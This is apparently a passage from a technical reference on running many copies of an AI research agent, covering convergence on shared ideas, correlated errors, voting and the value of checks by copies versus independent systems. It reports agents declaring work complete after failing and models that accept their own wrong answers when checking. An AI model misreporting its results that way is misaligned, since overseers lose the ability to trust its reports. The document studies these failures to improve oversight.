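Isolation can also make the copies work too long before stopping. The four-copy team in the running example should stop when its belief falls to 1/6, after 1.61 units of copy-time in total. If each copy sees only its own failures and applies the same threshold, each uses 1.61 units, and the four together use 6.44. The principal can prevent this without sharing results by having the scheduler count the team's total work.

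### What copies lose when they agree too early

Sharing results prevents waste, but the principal has a reason not to share everything at once, because copies that build on one another's best result stop looking elsewhere. Copies of one model may stop looking elsewhere even before they have shared anything.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the longest record of such a team in *Athanor*. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the raw version of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and asked them to train it to score as high as possible on six kinds of task. Each copy had eight processors. The copies could use public data but no stronger model as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice. After 104 hours, their model averaged 67.3 on the tasks, compared with 66.5 for the developer's instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B. On a second set of tests that the copies didn't know about,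 the averages were 48.2 and 47.9. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the copies' model matched the developer's. The work cost about $11,800.

Within the first hour, all four copies chose the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main source of training data. It supplied between 76% and 87% of the public data in each copy's first mixture. The copies had 447 datasets available, looked at 43 and used 27. None of them ran a controlled comparison of that collection against an alternative.

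They made this choice before they shared much. For almost sixteen hours they occasionally read one another's files, but they left each other no notes and copied none of each other's models. They could have read the files in the first hour, so the campaign is not a clean test of isolation. *AutoScientists* reports a cleaner test, in which isolated agents could see nothing of one another and five of six still began with the same improvement. Copies with the same training and the same task are likely to make the same first choice whether or not they can communicate.

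At hour 15.8, the operator told the copies that the result would depend on the team's best model, a rule missing from their instructions. One of them copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later. Sharing then brought quick gains. One copy had found that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, and that ordinary training didn't fix this because the model chose words more randomly during training. The copy changed the training so that the model always chose the most likely word in a quarter of its answers. Together with a rebuilt set of problems, this raised its model's score from 49.7 to 57.3, and all four copies adopted the change within six hours of its first use.

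From hour 21 on, every new best model combined training done by several copies. Among the final model's predecessors, one trained by a single copy had scored 61.7, and averaging models from different copies raised the score to 65.5. One copy noted that averaging two equally strong models with separate training histories gained about 2.7 points.

The best score reached 60 within the first day, then rose by only about seven points over the next three days. By the last day, almost every new model contained training by all four copies, so the copies were averaging closely related models. Zhou and colleagues think the team was most clearly limited by how few different ideas it had.

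At hour 36, one copy noticed that all the team's models depended on one collection of data, and it began a new line from the raw model using other sources. The new line stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62, and mixing the two weakened the model's logic, so the copy dropped the new line after one round of experiments. A second alternative also scored lower, and the team dropped it after one round too. The alternatives may have been worse, but they were competing with a model that four copies had been improving for more than a day, and a better line of research could easily look worse that early.

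### How general the narrowing is

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers narrowed in the same way across many more attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned groups of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce particular faults in small models. Each group shared a survey of the literature, a forum with the code of every attempt, and a ranking by score. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on better answers that it had produced itself. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

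Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature, which the agents had also read in the same survey. On two other faults, though, the agents switched to another kind of training once it scored better. How widely a group explored had no clear relation to how well it did. If the standard method is good, agreeing on it early saves time, so a principal shouldn't treat convergence itself as a problem.

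On sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. This fits the evidence from *AutoScientists* that sharing helps, but each figure comes from a single run. In another comparison in the same series, the intact system achieved 29.4%, so two runs of the intact system differed by about as much as the runs with and without the forum.

A narrowing search is harder to spot than these percentages suggest. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed single research agents through 500 rounds of editing on four tasks. The agents changed different lines of code throughout, so a simple comparison of the edits showed no loss of variety. But when the researchers grouped the edits by purpose, the number of groups fell by 50% to 70%. For example, an agent could repeatedly try adjusting the learning rate, and each edit would look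 new because it was in a different place in the code.

The narrower search also produced less reliable gains. By round 300, the agents had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on the score they were optimising as on separate tests. The agents in the study worked alone, but a shared ranking may spread the same habit, since it shows every copy which kind of edit last raised the score.

He and colleagues also tested a remedy with three parts. The first favours kinds of edit the agent has recently neglected. The second rejects proposals too similar to edits the agent has already accepted. The third runs a separate test every ten rounds and undoes recent work if the main score has improved by too much more than the score on that test. With all three, the loss of variety shrank by 69.1%, and the share of the gain that carried over to tests no part of the system had used rose by 83.7%. The agents improved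 their main score about as fast as before.

### Starting again with the files but not the conversation

In *Fork-and-Flush*, the paper discussed earlier for its schedule of alternating parallel and serial work, eight independent runs of one agent on a programming problem settled into five distinct groups of solutions, which the paper calls idea basins. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run mostly stayed in its group, and more computing time didn't close the gaps between runs.

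This qualifies the lesson of *Athanor*. Separate copies may try different approaches to one problem and similar approaches to another, perhaps because only some problems have an obvious first answer. Even in the favourable case, eight runs produced only five approaches. The principal can find out which to expect by running a few copies separately for a short time and comparing what they try.

*Fork-and-Flush* gives the new copies at each branching point all the files from the best run so far but none of its conversation. The files preserve the run's progress. Clearing the conversation makes it easier for the copies to question the plan behind those files, because an agent that rereads its own reasoning tends to resume it.

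This schedule averaged 0.78 over 13 long tasks, each scored on a scale from 0 to 1. At equal cost, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four independent runs averaged 0.54. The paper tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks.

| Schedule | Average score on 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the conversation, no branching | 0.55 |
| Branching, conversation kept | 0.57 |
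| Both | 0.71 |

The combined schedule had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking problem, where one uninterrupted run averaged 155.3 and the combined schedule averaged 144.6. An agent may do worse when it loses long chains of reasoning that it hasn't written into its files.

The schedule also discards what the losing branches learned. A new copy inherits the winner's files but gets no record of which ideas failed in other branches. Passing on a short list of those failures would be an obvious improvement, although the paper doesn't test it.

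### What to share first

For copies with a common goal, the principal should begin by sharing failures. A record of what each copy tried and how it failed lets the others avoid repeating it, without telling them which solution to build on. *AutoScientists* supports this most directly, since a third of the budget went to duplicated work. But its agents also shared successes, and none of these experiments shared failures alone, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

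The record of a failed experiment should describe it precisely, because an idea can fail because of a bad setting or a bug. In *AutoScientists*, the analysts may propose something in a range that the list of dead ends rules out if they explain what is different this time. A list of failures also doesn't supply new ideas. Gao and colleagues gave a single agent and their team of agents the same strong starting program and the same list of dead ends. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

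The copies should share leading solutions later. A copy that sees a good program on the first morning will probably start from it, and by evening there may be no independent alternative left. The principal can let the copies work apart for a fixed amount of copy-time, then compare their best results and share the best one, much like the schedule in *Fork-and-Flush*. The gain from averaging models with separate histories in *Athanor* also suggests that waiting helps, since those histories existed only because the copies had worked mostly apart for the first sixteen hours. No study here compares immediate with delayed sharing while keeping everything else equal, so the best delay is still a guess.

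A delay also gives the principal time to remove lucky results. The copies in *Athanor* tested 23 of their best models more than once, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If every copy adopts a solution that scored well only by luck, all later comparisons start from a false baseline. Gao and colleagues therefore adopt a slightly better program as the new shared one only if the improvement appears again with a second random seed.

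The delay shouldn't apply to a breakthrough that settles the question. In the one-off example with four copies, hiding a genuine success for 0.1 units of time wastes 0.3 units of copy-time, a tenth of what the discovery is worth, because the other three copies keep searching. The principal should confirm such a success quickly, using checkers who have not seen the finder's reasoning, and then share it with all the copies.

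Different starting directions come last because the evidence for them is weakest. If four copies would all choose the same data, one could tell three of them to choose something else. In the comparison of parallel teams described earlier, two agents with different approaches did well. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers, the group did no better than usual. In *AutoScientists*, teams fixed in advance reached 0.9833, while teams that the agents formed themselves and then kept reached 0.9806.

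Assigning copies different starting ideas may not keep their work different for long. Chen and colleagues told each agent to try its assigned idea faithfully first, then let it switch to anything that clearly worked better. Copies with the same training and a shared ranking could soon return to the same method. Encouraging variety throughout the run may work better, and He and colleagues' remedy does this by favouring neglected kinds of edit. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by accepting only proposals that a judge rated as novel. The resulting methods did at least as well on the main score. In a separate audit of behaviour, they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

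A principal who does assign directions should give each one a protected share of copy-time, so that the copies cannot drop a new direction after one round of competition with a more developed one. In the laboratory's search for better training data, one copy might have to work without the most popular source until it has used a quarter of the group's copy-time. If the popular source is the best, the principal wastes most of that quarter, so the rule makes sense only when a different answer would be very valuable. Zhou and colleagues suggest building the team from different models as another way to get variety, but they have not yet tried it.

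## Measuring how much independent evidence the copies give

Suppose four copies analyse the same training runs and all conclude that the new choice of data would cut the cost of training by 30%. Their agreement may give the principal little more evidence than one copy's conclusion would, because copies that pick the same dataset within their first hour may also misread a result in the same way.

Part of the error in such an estimate varies randomly from copy to copy, since one copy may happen to compare two lucky training runs and another two unlucky ones. These errors largely cancel when the principal averages the estimates. The rest of the error is common to all the copies. If every copy fails to account for the cheaper processors used in the new runs, every estimate is too high, and averaging even a thousand of them does not remove the error.

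### The effective number of copies

Write σ² for the variance of one copy's error and ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two copies. This error correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To get the variance of the average of N estimates, add up the variances and covariances of all the errors and divide by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is

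[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Extra copies shrink the term (1 − ρ)/N, which comes from random variation, but leave the first ρ as it is. The average of N independent copies would have a variance of σ²/N. The effective number of copies is how many independent ones would do as well as the N correlated ones, which comes to

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. However large N becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

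| Error correlation ρ | 4 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If one copy's estimate of the saving is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of fifty independent copies would be off by about 1.4 points. If the copies' errors were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the average would be off by about 7.1 points.

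The formula leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. If the copies overstate every saving by 5 points, their average estimate will too, and the principal has to measure and correct this bias separately.

### Majority votes

Many questions, such as whether a claimed improvement is real, call for a verdict rather than a number. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if judges vote on such a question, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. A large enough jury is almost certain to. Nine such judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time.

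Copies that share errors can do much worse than independent copies with the same individual accuracy. Suppose all the copies fail together on a fifth of the questions because of a shared blind spot, and on the rest each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each copy is still right 70% of the time overall, but nine copies reach a correct majority on only 79.8% of the questions, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 80%.

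The error correlation in that example is 0.58. At the same correlation, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single copy. Suppose every copy is right on 58% of the questions, and on the remaining 42% each copy is right only 29% of the time. Each copy is again right 70% of the time overall, and ρ is again 0.58, but on those 42% most copies are usually wrong. A majority vote of nine copies is right 61% of the time, and with more copies its accuracy falls toward 58%.

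*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the variance formula to votes and concludes that adding voters doesn't guarantee a more reliable majority when ρ is positive. The two examples show that ρ alone can't predict the majority's reliability. For repeated samples from one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the other quantity needed, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The accuracy of the vote approaches that share as the number of samples grows. A principal who plans to let copies vote therefore needs to know both the share and ρ.

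### Measurements on copies of one model

Several recent studies sample many answers to the same question from the same model and compare the errors. They differ in which errors they compare, so their figures aren't interchangeable.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning problems agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave fifteen open models 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models produced 2.5 million answers before seeing one another's.

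*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied the mistakes a program made when marking a small model's solutions to about 25,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 models on four checking tasks, including reviews of short programs with planted bugs.

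| Study | Error compared | Compared over | ρ within one model | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one | Answers with the same true label | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 out of 10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | How far an estimate is too high or too low, in powers of ten | Fermi questions | 0.91 | 1.10 out of 30 |
| Xin | A wrong mark from the automatic checker | Mathematics problems | 0.53 | 1.70 out of 8 |
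| Li and Hai | Approving a bad case or rejecting a good one | Cases of the same kind, good or bad | 0.84 on average, on a hidden scale | Not comparable |

Xin's figure is the easiest to misuse because it measures how strongly the checker's errors correlate across copies, not how often the model repeats a mistake. The checker sometimes rejects a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. If eight copies write a square root in the same unexpected form, the checker may reject all eight. The correlation was near zero for answers that differed only in their unit labels and about 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin points out that some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems. The result is a warning against treating eight copies' passes on the same flawed automatic test as eight independent passes.

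Li and Hai treat each yes-or-no verdict as depending on a hidden score and estimate the correlation between those scores. This gives higher numbers than comparing the verdicts directly, so their 0.84 doesn't belong in the formula for the effective number. They still found that taking the majority of three runs of one model barely improved on a single run.

To explain these correlations in the Fermi study, Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into the model's average error on that question and the particular answer's deviation from that average. The deviations of two copies were essentially unrelated, so the copies behaved like independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong number. Averaging many copies therefore gives a precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but doesn't remove its average error on each question, which accounted for about nine tenths of the variance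 in its errors. Teams of thirty reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%. If the draws had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Discussion made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. When copies in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Copies that revised their answers alone improved in accuracy at least as much. The principal should therefore collect the copies' answers before they discuss them, because agreement afterwards is much weaker evidence.

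All these correlations depend on the set of questions. A set that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones will give a high ρ, because one copy's failure reveals a lot about how hard the question was. The models in the Fermi study were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran with their extended reasoning turned off. A research agent can test a guess against data, which may remove some errors that quick estimates share, but none of these four studies measures how much.

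### Changing the instructions or the model

The easiest way to make copies differ is to raise the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with four models. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the teams' error changed by at most about 1%.

A team can have a lower ρ and still be less accurate. Suppose the common error has a variance of 9 and the random error a variance of 1. Then ρ is 0.9, and the average of ten copies has an error variance of 9.1. If the principal makes the copies more erratic, so that the random error also has a variance of 9, ρ falls to 0.5. The effective number of copies rises from 1.1 to 1.8, but the error variance of the average also rises, to 9.9. The effective number rises because it compares the average with a single copy, and each copy is now less accurate. The principal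 should count a change as an improvement only if it reduces the common error and makes the team more accurate.

Two studies found no clear benefit from giving agents different instructions, which might lead them to approach a problem differently. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving each voter its own strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't help. In the Fermi study, giving each agent its own template for breaking down the problem improved a mixed team by 4.6%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of interventions tested.

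An answer from a differently trained model adds more independent evidence than an answer from another copy, though less than one might expect from a different developer's model. On the Fermi questions, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two copies of one model. By the formula, one answer from each of two equally accurate models is worth 1.26 independent answers, more than any number of copies of one model can provide when their errors have a correlation of 0.91.

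Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Over 1,000 questions, the average error correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine gave as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone.

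These questions are partly a matter of interpretation, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the result was similar on a task with clear right answers, where nine judges gave as much evidence as 1.99 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Li and Hai report about 0.6 for models from different families, which looks much worse than Kohli's 0.39. Most of the gap comes from their hidden scale. For judges that are wrong a third of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.40, so the two studies roughly agree. In Li and Hai's basic model, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

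Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is the accuracy of one judge and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is 14%, so an unlimited supply of such judges would remove less than a third of a single judge's 20% error rate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes.

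Whether two models come from the same company is a poor predictor of how independent they are. In Kohli's panel, two models from one company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

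These agreement rates can't stand in for ρ in the formula, but they do show that models tend to give the same wrong answers as well as find the same questions difficult. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for shared developers and similar sizes. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all reject an answer wrongly marked correct and might choose the same alternative. Still, the trend gives a principal less reason to hope that better models will also be more independent. Shared mistakes also directly affect checking, since models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves by accepting wrong answers that they would have given.

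A panel of models can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The average model scored about 75%, so voting was much better than picking a model at random, and the paper's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help goes too far. The vote lost to the best model partly because weak models, one of which scored only 58%, counted as much as strong ones.

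Accuracy therefore matters as much as independence when choosing a second model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the same models in separate teams. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model. Turkmen and colleagues are more optimistic about mixing. They start with one model and keep adding whichever adds the most information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. On two sets of questions and one set of film reviews, this beat choosing the most accurate models for the same number of queries. Their method needs questions with known answers to learn where each model fails.

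If the principal adds a different model to a team of copies, that model should get more than one vote in fifty. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of models with nearly identical errors supplies about one effective vote but decides a simple majority. The principal can avoid this by having each family settle on an answer, then giving each family one vote. This helps only if every family is right more often than not, and it loses any independent information the larger family had.

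### When more copies do raise success

A low effective number of copies means the principal gains less from averaging answers or counting votes. Repeated attempts can still be useful if a reliable test can identify a correct answer, because only one copy then needs to find it.

If each copy independently solves a question with probability q, at least one of N copies solves it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 5%, at least one of fifty copies succeeds 92% of the time. A majority vote would almost never help here, since about 47 of the fifty would be wrong.

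With a perfect test, the two examples with ρ = 0.58 give different results. Where all copies share a blind spot on a fifth of the questions, nine copies stay at 80%, because none of them answers any of that fifth correctly. Where each copy is right 29% of the time on the hard questions, nine copies succeed on 98% of all questions, although their majority is right on only 61%. The principal therefore needs to find out whether the copies fail every time on a hard question or only most of the time.

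The legal questions give little evidence for this. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, but each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time. The figure means little without a test that can pick out the right option. It would be far more impressive for a proof or a working program, which nobody is likely to produce by guessing.

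Voting can also work without a test if the wrong answers are scattered. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* notes that the correct answer can be the most common one even when each copy is right less than half the time. Suppose each of fifty copies has a 30% chance of deriving the right formula, and the copies that fail make unrelated mistakes. The right formula gets about fifteen votes, and no wrong one gets more than a few. Voting is less likely to work when one wrong answer is especially tempting, as it often was on the legal and multiple-choice questions.

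### Estimating the correlation for one's own task

Published correlations were measured on other tasks, so a principal should measure the correlation on her own, using questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. The laboratory could collect reports on old training-data experiments whose results it has since confirmed or overturned, and plant errors in some of the sound reports. She should avoid published results, because the answers may have been in the copies' training data.

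Several copies then judge each report separately, with the same instructions and tools as in real use. Suppose five copies judge whether the improvement claimed in each of 200 reports is real. All five are right on 120 reports, all five are wrong on 40, and three of the five are right on the remaining 40.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, ρ compares two rates. Pick two copies that judged the same report. The chance that exactly one of them was right is 12%, because six of the ten possible pairs are split on a fifth of the reports. Now pick two verdicts on unrelated reports. Since 72% of all verdicts are right, the chance that exactly one is right is 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%. The estimate is

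ρ = 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70.

Five copies then give as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, and no number of copies gives more than about 1.4 would. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) makes an equivalent calculation for coding benchmarks by separating differences between problems from variation between runs. For numerical estimates, the principal can correlate the copies' signed errors instead, as Fortuna and Bertalanič did.

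She should repeat the calculation separately for sound and unsound reports. Copies that approve everything are right about every sound report and wrong about every unsound one. If she pools the two groups, ρ comes out as 1, but the fault is that the copies can't tell good work from bad. Li and Hai also found that the correlation can differ between good and bad cases, and a principal may care much more about wrongly approved claims.

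The principal should next look only at the cases where copies were wrong. Two accurate copies will agree most of the time because both are right, so their overall agreement overstates how much they share mistakes. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the principal should also ask each copy for its reason, or for an estimate of the improvement, and check whether the wrong answers match in detail. If all five copies missed a planted bug because they trusted the same summary file, changing that file may help more than adding copies.

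Hard cases need a separate check because the principal will most want a second opinion on them. In the example, the copies had some trouble with 80 reports. On these alone, ρ is only 0.29, but the copies are wrong 70% of the time and their majority is wrong on half of the reports. It is better to choose the hard cases in advance, using human reviewers' ratings, than by how the copies did. For each group of cases, the principal should record ρ, the accuracy of one copy, the accuracy of the majority and the share of cases on which every copy failed.

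Estimates from a small set of questions can be far off. For one type of answer, Xin's estimate went from 0 with 29 problems to 0.66 with 243. Kohli's effective number settled after about 200 questions. Running the same few questions more times is a poor substitute for adding questions, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which questions are in the set. To get a margin of error, the principal can repeatedly draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, keeping all the verdicts on each question together, and recalculate ρ each time.

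Researchers can sometimes estimate ρ without known answers. Zhang and Martinez fit a statistical model to how many of a copy's repeated ratings are positive, and prove that this generally requires at least five ratings per item. The method also requires the copy to accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and it fails as ρ approaches 1, because a copy that always gives the same wrong answer looks as consistent as one that is always right. The usual version, which assumes that repeated ratings are independent once the true answer is fixed, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tested. It is therefore worth collecting even a modest set of cases with confirmed answers.

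The same set can help the principal choose a differently trained system as a checker, but overall accuracy isn't enough to decide by. Suppose one candidate is right on 80% of the reports but catches only 5 of the 40 that every copy got wrong, while another is right on 70% and catches 25 of those 40. The second may be the better checker for these copies, but it will also raise more false alarms, so somebody needs to have time to investigate the disagreements.

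## Acting on the copies' failures and claimed discoveries

After a few weeks, a principal who runs copies on a doubtful line of research will have to interpret either a long record of failures or a copy's report that it has found something. Shared errors make both look more conclusive than they are. Fifty failures are weaker evidence against the line if all fifty copies missed the same idea. Similarly, five confirmations give less support to a claimed discovery if all five checkers would make the same mistake.

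### When a good line is out of the copies' reach

In Keller and colleagues' model, anyone who works on a good line for long enough will succeed, but copies with a shared blind spot may fail however long they work. The following extension is this reference's own arithmetic on the running example, not a published result.

Suppose that no copy can succeed on three in ten good lines, however long it works. For example, the better choice of training data may depend on an idea that the model's training led it to dismiss. Let q be the probability that a good line is out of reach in this way, so q = 0.3. If the line is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, it is good and within reach with probability 0.35, good but out of reach with probability 0.15, and bad with probability 0.5.

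Failures are evidence only against a line that is good and within reach, because in the other two cases the copies would fail anyway. After A units of copy-time without a breakthrough, the weight on that possibility has shrunk to 0.35e^(−A), and the belief that the line is good is

(0.15 + 0.35e^(−A)) / (0.65 + 0.35e^(−A)).

This falls toward 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, and no amount of failure takes it lower. The belief that these copies can succeed is

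0.35e^(−A) / (0.65 + 0.35e^(−A)),

which does fall to 0.

When to stop the copies depends on the belief that they can succeed, since a good line yields nothing if they can't succeed on it. For a team of four, the stopping belief is still 1/6, but the belief starts at 0.35 rather than 0.5, so it reaches 1/6 after 0.99 units of copy-time, compared with 1.61 in the original model. At that point, the line still has a 36% chance of being good.

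Out of 100 such lines, 50 are good on average. The copies crack 22 of these, miss 13 through bad luck, and cannot crack the other 15 because of their blind spot. The principal therefore stops work on 78 lines, of which 28 are good. If she overlooks the blind spot, she runs the copies for 1.61 units and, when they fail, puts the chance that the line is good at 17%, when it is actually 31%.

| Share of good lines out of reach (q) | Copy-time before four copies stop | Belief that the line is good when they stop | Lowest that this belief could fall |
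|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 36% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 44% | 33% |

A given blind spot cuts every team's budget by the same amount of copy-time. With q = 0.3 the cut is 0.62 units, which is small for fifty copies with a budget of 3.93. A single copy had only 0.69 units, so it is left with about 0.07 and should do almost no work.

Nobody seems to have measured q for whole lines of research. A laboratory could estimate it roughly by giving the copies questions that people answered too late for the answers to be in the training data, then measuring the share that no copy solves even with generous copy-time. Partial successes also make it easier to justify extending the sliding deadline. If a copy has already made the new data work a little on a small model, the line is probably not wholly out of reach.

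### Switching instead of abandoning

When the copies stop, the principal can abandon the line or hand it to a differently trained system. Among the 78 lines in the example, more copies of the same model could crack only the 13 that the first copies missed through bad luck. That is 1 in 6, too few to justify running more. A different system with the same cost and speed is worth trying if it can crack more than 13 of the 28 good lines that remain.

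A system with a 30% blind spot unrelated to the copies' could solve about 20 of the 28. Its chance of success would start at 25%, and four instances should work for another 0.52 units before giving up. A stronger model with the same blind spot as the copies could solve only 13. The principal should therefore choose a replacement less for its average score than for its ability to succeed where the copies fail.

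The stopping point of 0.99 assumes that nothing comes after the copies. If another worthwhile system is available, every extra hour the copies run delays it, so the principal should switch sooner. Suppose the other system is just as fast and cheap, and has an unrelated blind spot of the same size. Then she has no reason to wait for failures, and the best plan is to divide the work equally between the two systems from the start and stop both after 1.32 units in total. By then they have cracked 28 of the 50 good lines instead of 22. If the second system is slow to set up or expensive, the best time to switch moves back toward 0.99.

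The replacement may be a newer model. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. Their example is Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%, according to Astra's developer. An entry in the copies' list of dead ends should therefore read "Opus 4.8 failed at this after 0.99 units", with the date, rather than "this doesn't work". The principal can then reopen the entry when a new model comes out, although a successor trained on similar data may have the same blind spot.

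### How much a passed check is worth

In the model, a breakthrough proves that a line of research is good, but in practice the principal receives only an agent's claim of a breakthrough, and agents often claim success when they have failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows, of which the best configurations completed 20. Among the failed runs whose endings that study examined, three quarters ended with a message that the work was complete.

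Suppose that a claimed breakthrough has a 30% chance of being true before anyone checks it, which is close to the rate in one large search. Researchers had an AI system screen 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It flagged 212 candidate solutions, and 63 of the 200 they graded were correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that only 13 were meaningful and that most were rediscoveries, so a correct claim may still not be a discovery.

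Suppose a checker passes a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises its probability from 30% to 66%. Five passes from checkers with unrelated errors multiply the odds by 4.5 five times, which raises the probability to 99.9%.

Copies of one agent do not err independently. Suppose a tenth of false claims fool every copy, and each copy passes any other false claim one time in nine. A single copy still passes 20% of false claims, so the principal would notice nothing unusual in its record.

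| Checks that the claim has passed | Belief that it is true |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One copy | 66% |
| Five checkers with unrelated errors | 99.9% |
| Two copies that share errors | 76% |
| Five copies that share errors | 72% |
| Ten copies that share errors | 60% |
| One copy and one independent system | 90% |

The belief falls after the second copy because a true claim has a 10% chance of failing each new check, while a false claim that fools every copy always passes. Each further pass is therefore slight evidence against the claim. This assumes that a true claim passes or fails each check independently. If a true claim that passes one copy's check passes them all, the belief levels off at 79%, however many copies agree.

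Two checks, one by a copy and one by an independent system, do better than that. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so suppose that half of the claims that fool every copy also fool the other system. Two passes then give 84%.

### What happens when models check models

Experiments support the example's main assumption, that a model is a poor judge of work like its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with each model both solving problems and judging solutions. The study measured a checker's value as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the worked example, one pass has a gain of 66% − 30%, or 36 percentage points.

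Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models from another family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. This may be partly because recent models already check themselves while solving, so a second check by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from two older families.

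Checking helped most on logic and mathematics problems, where an answer is often much easier to test than to find, as with a Sudoku. It helped least where checking a fact requires knowing it already. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller for current research agents.

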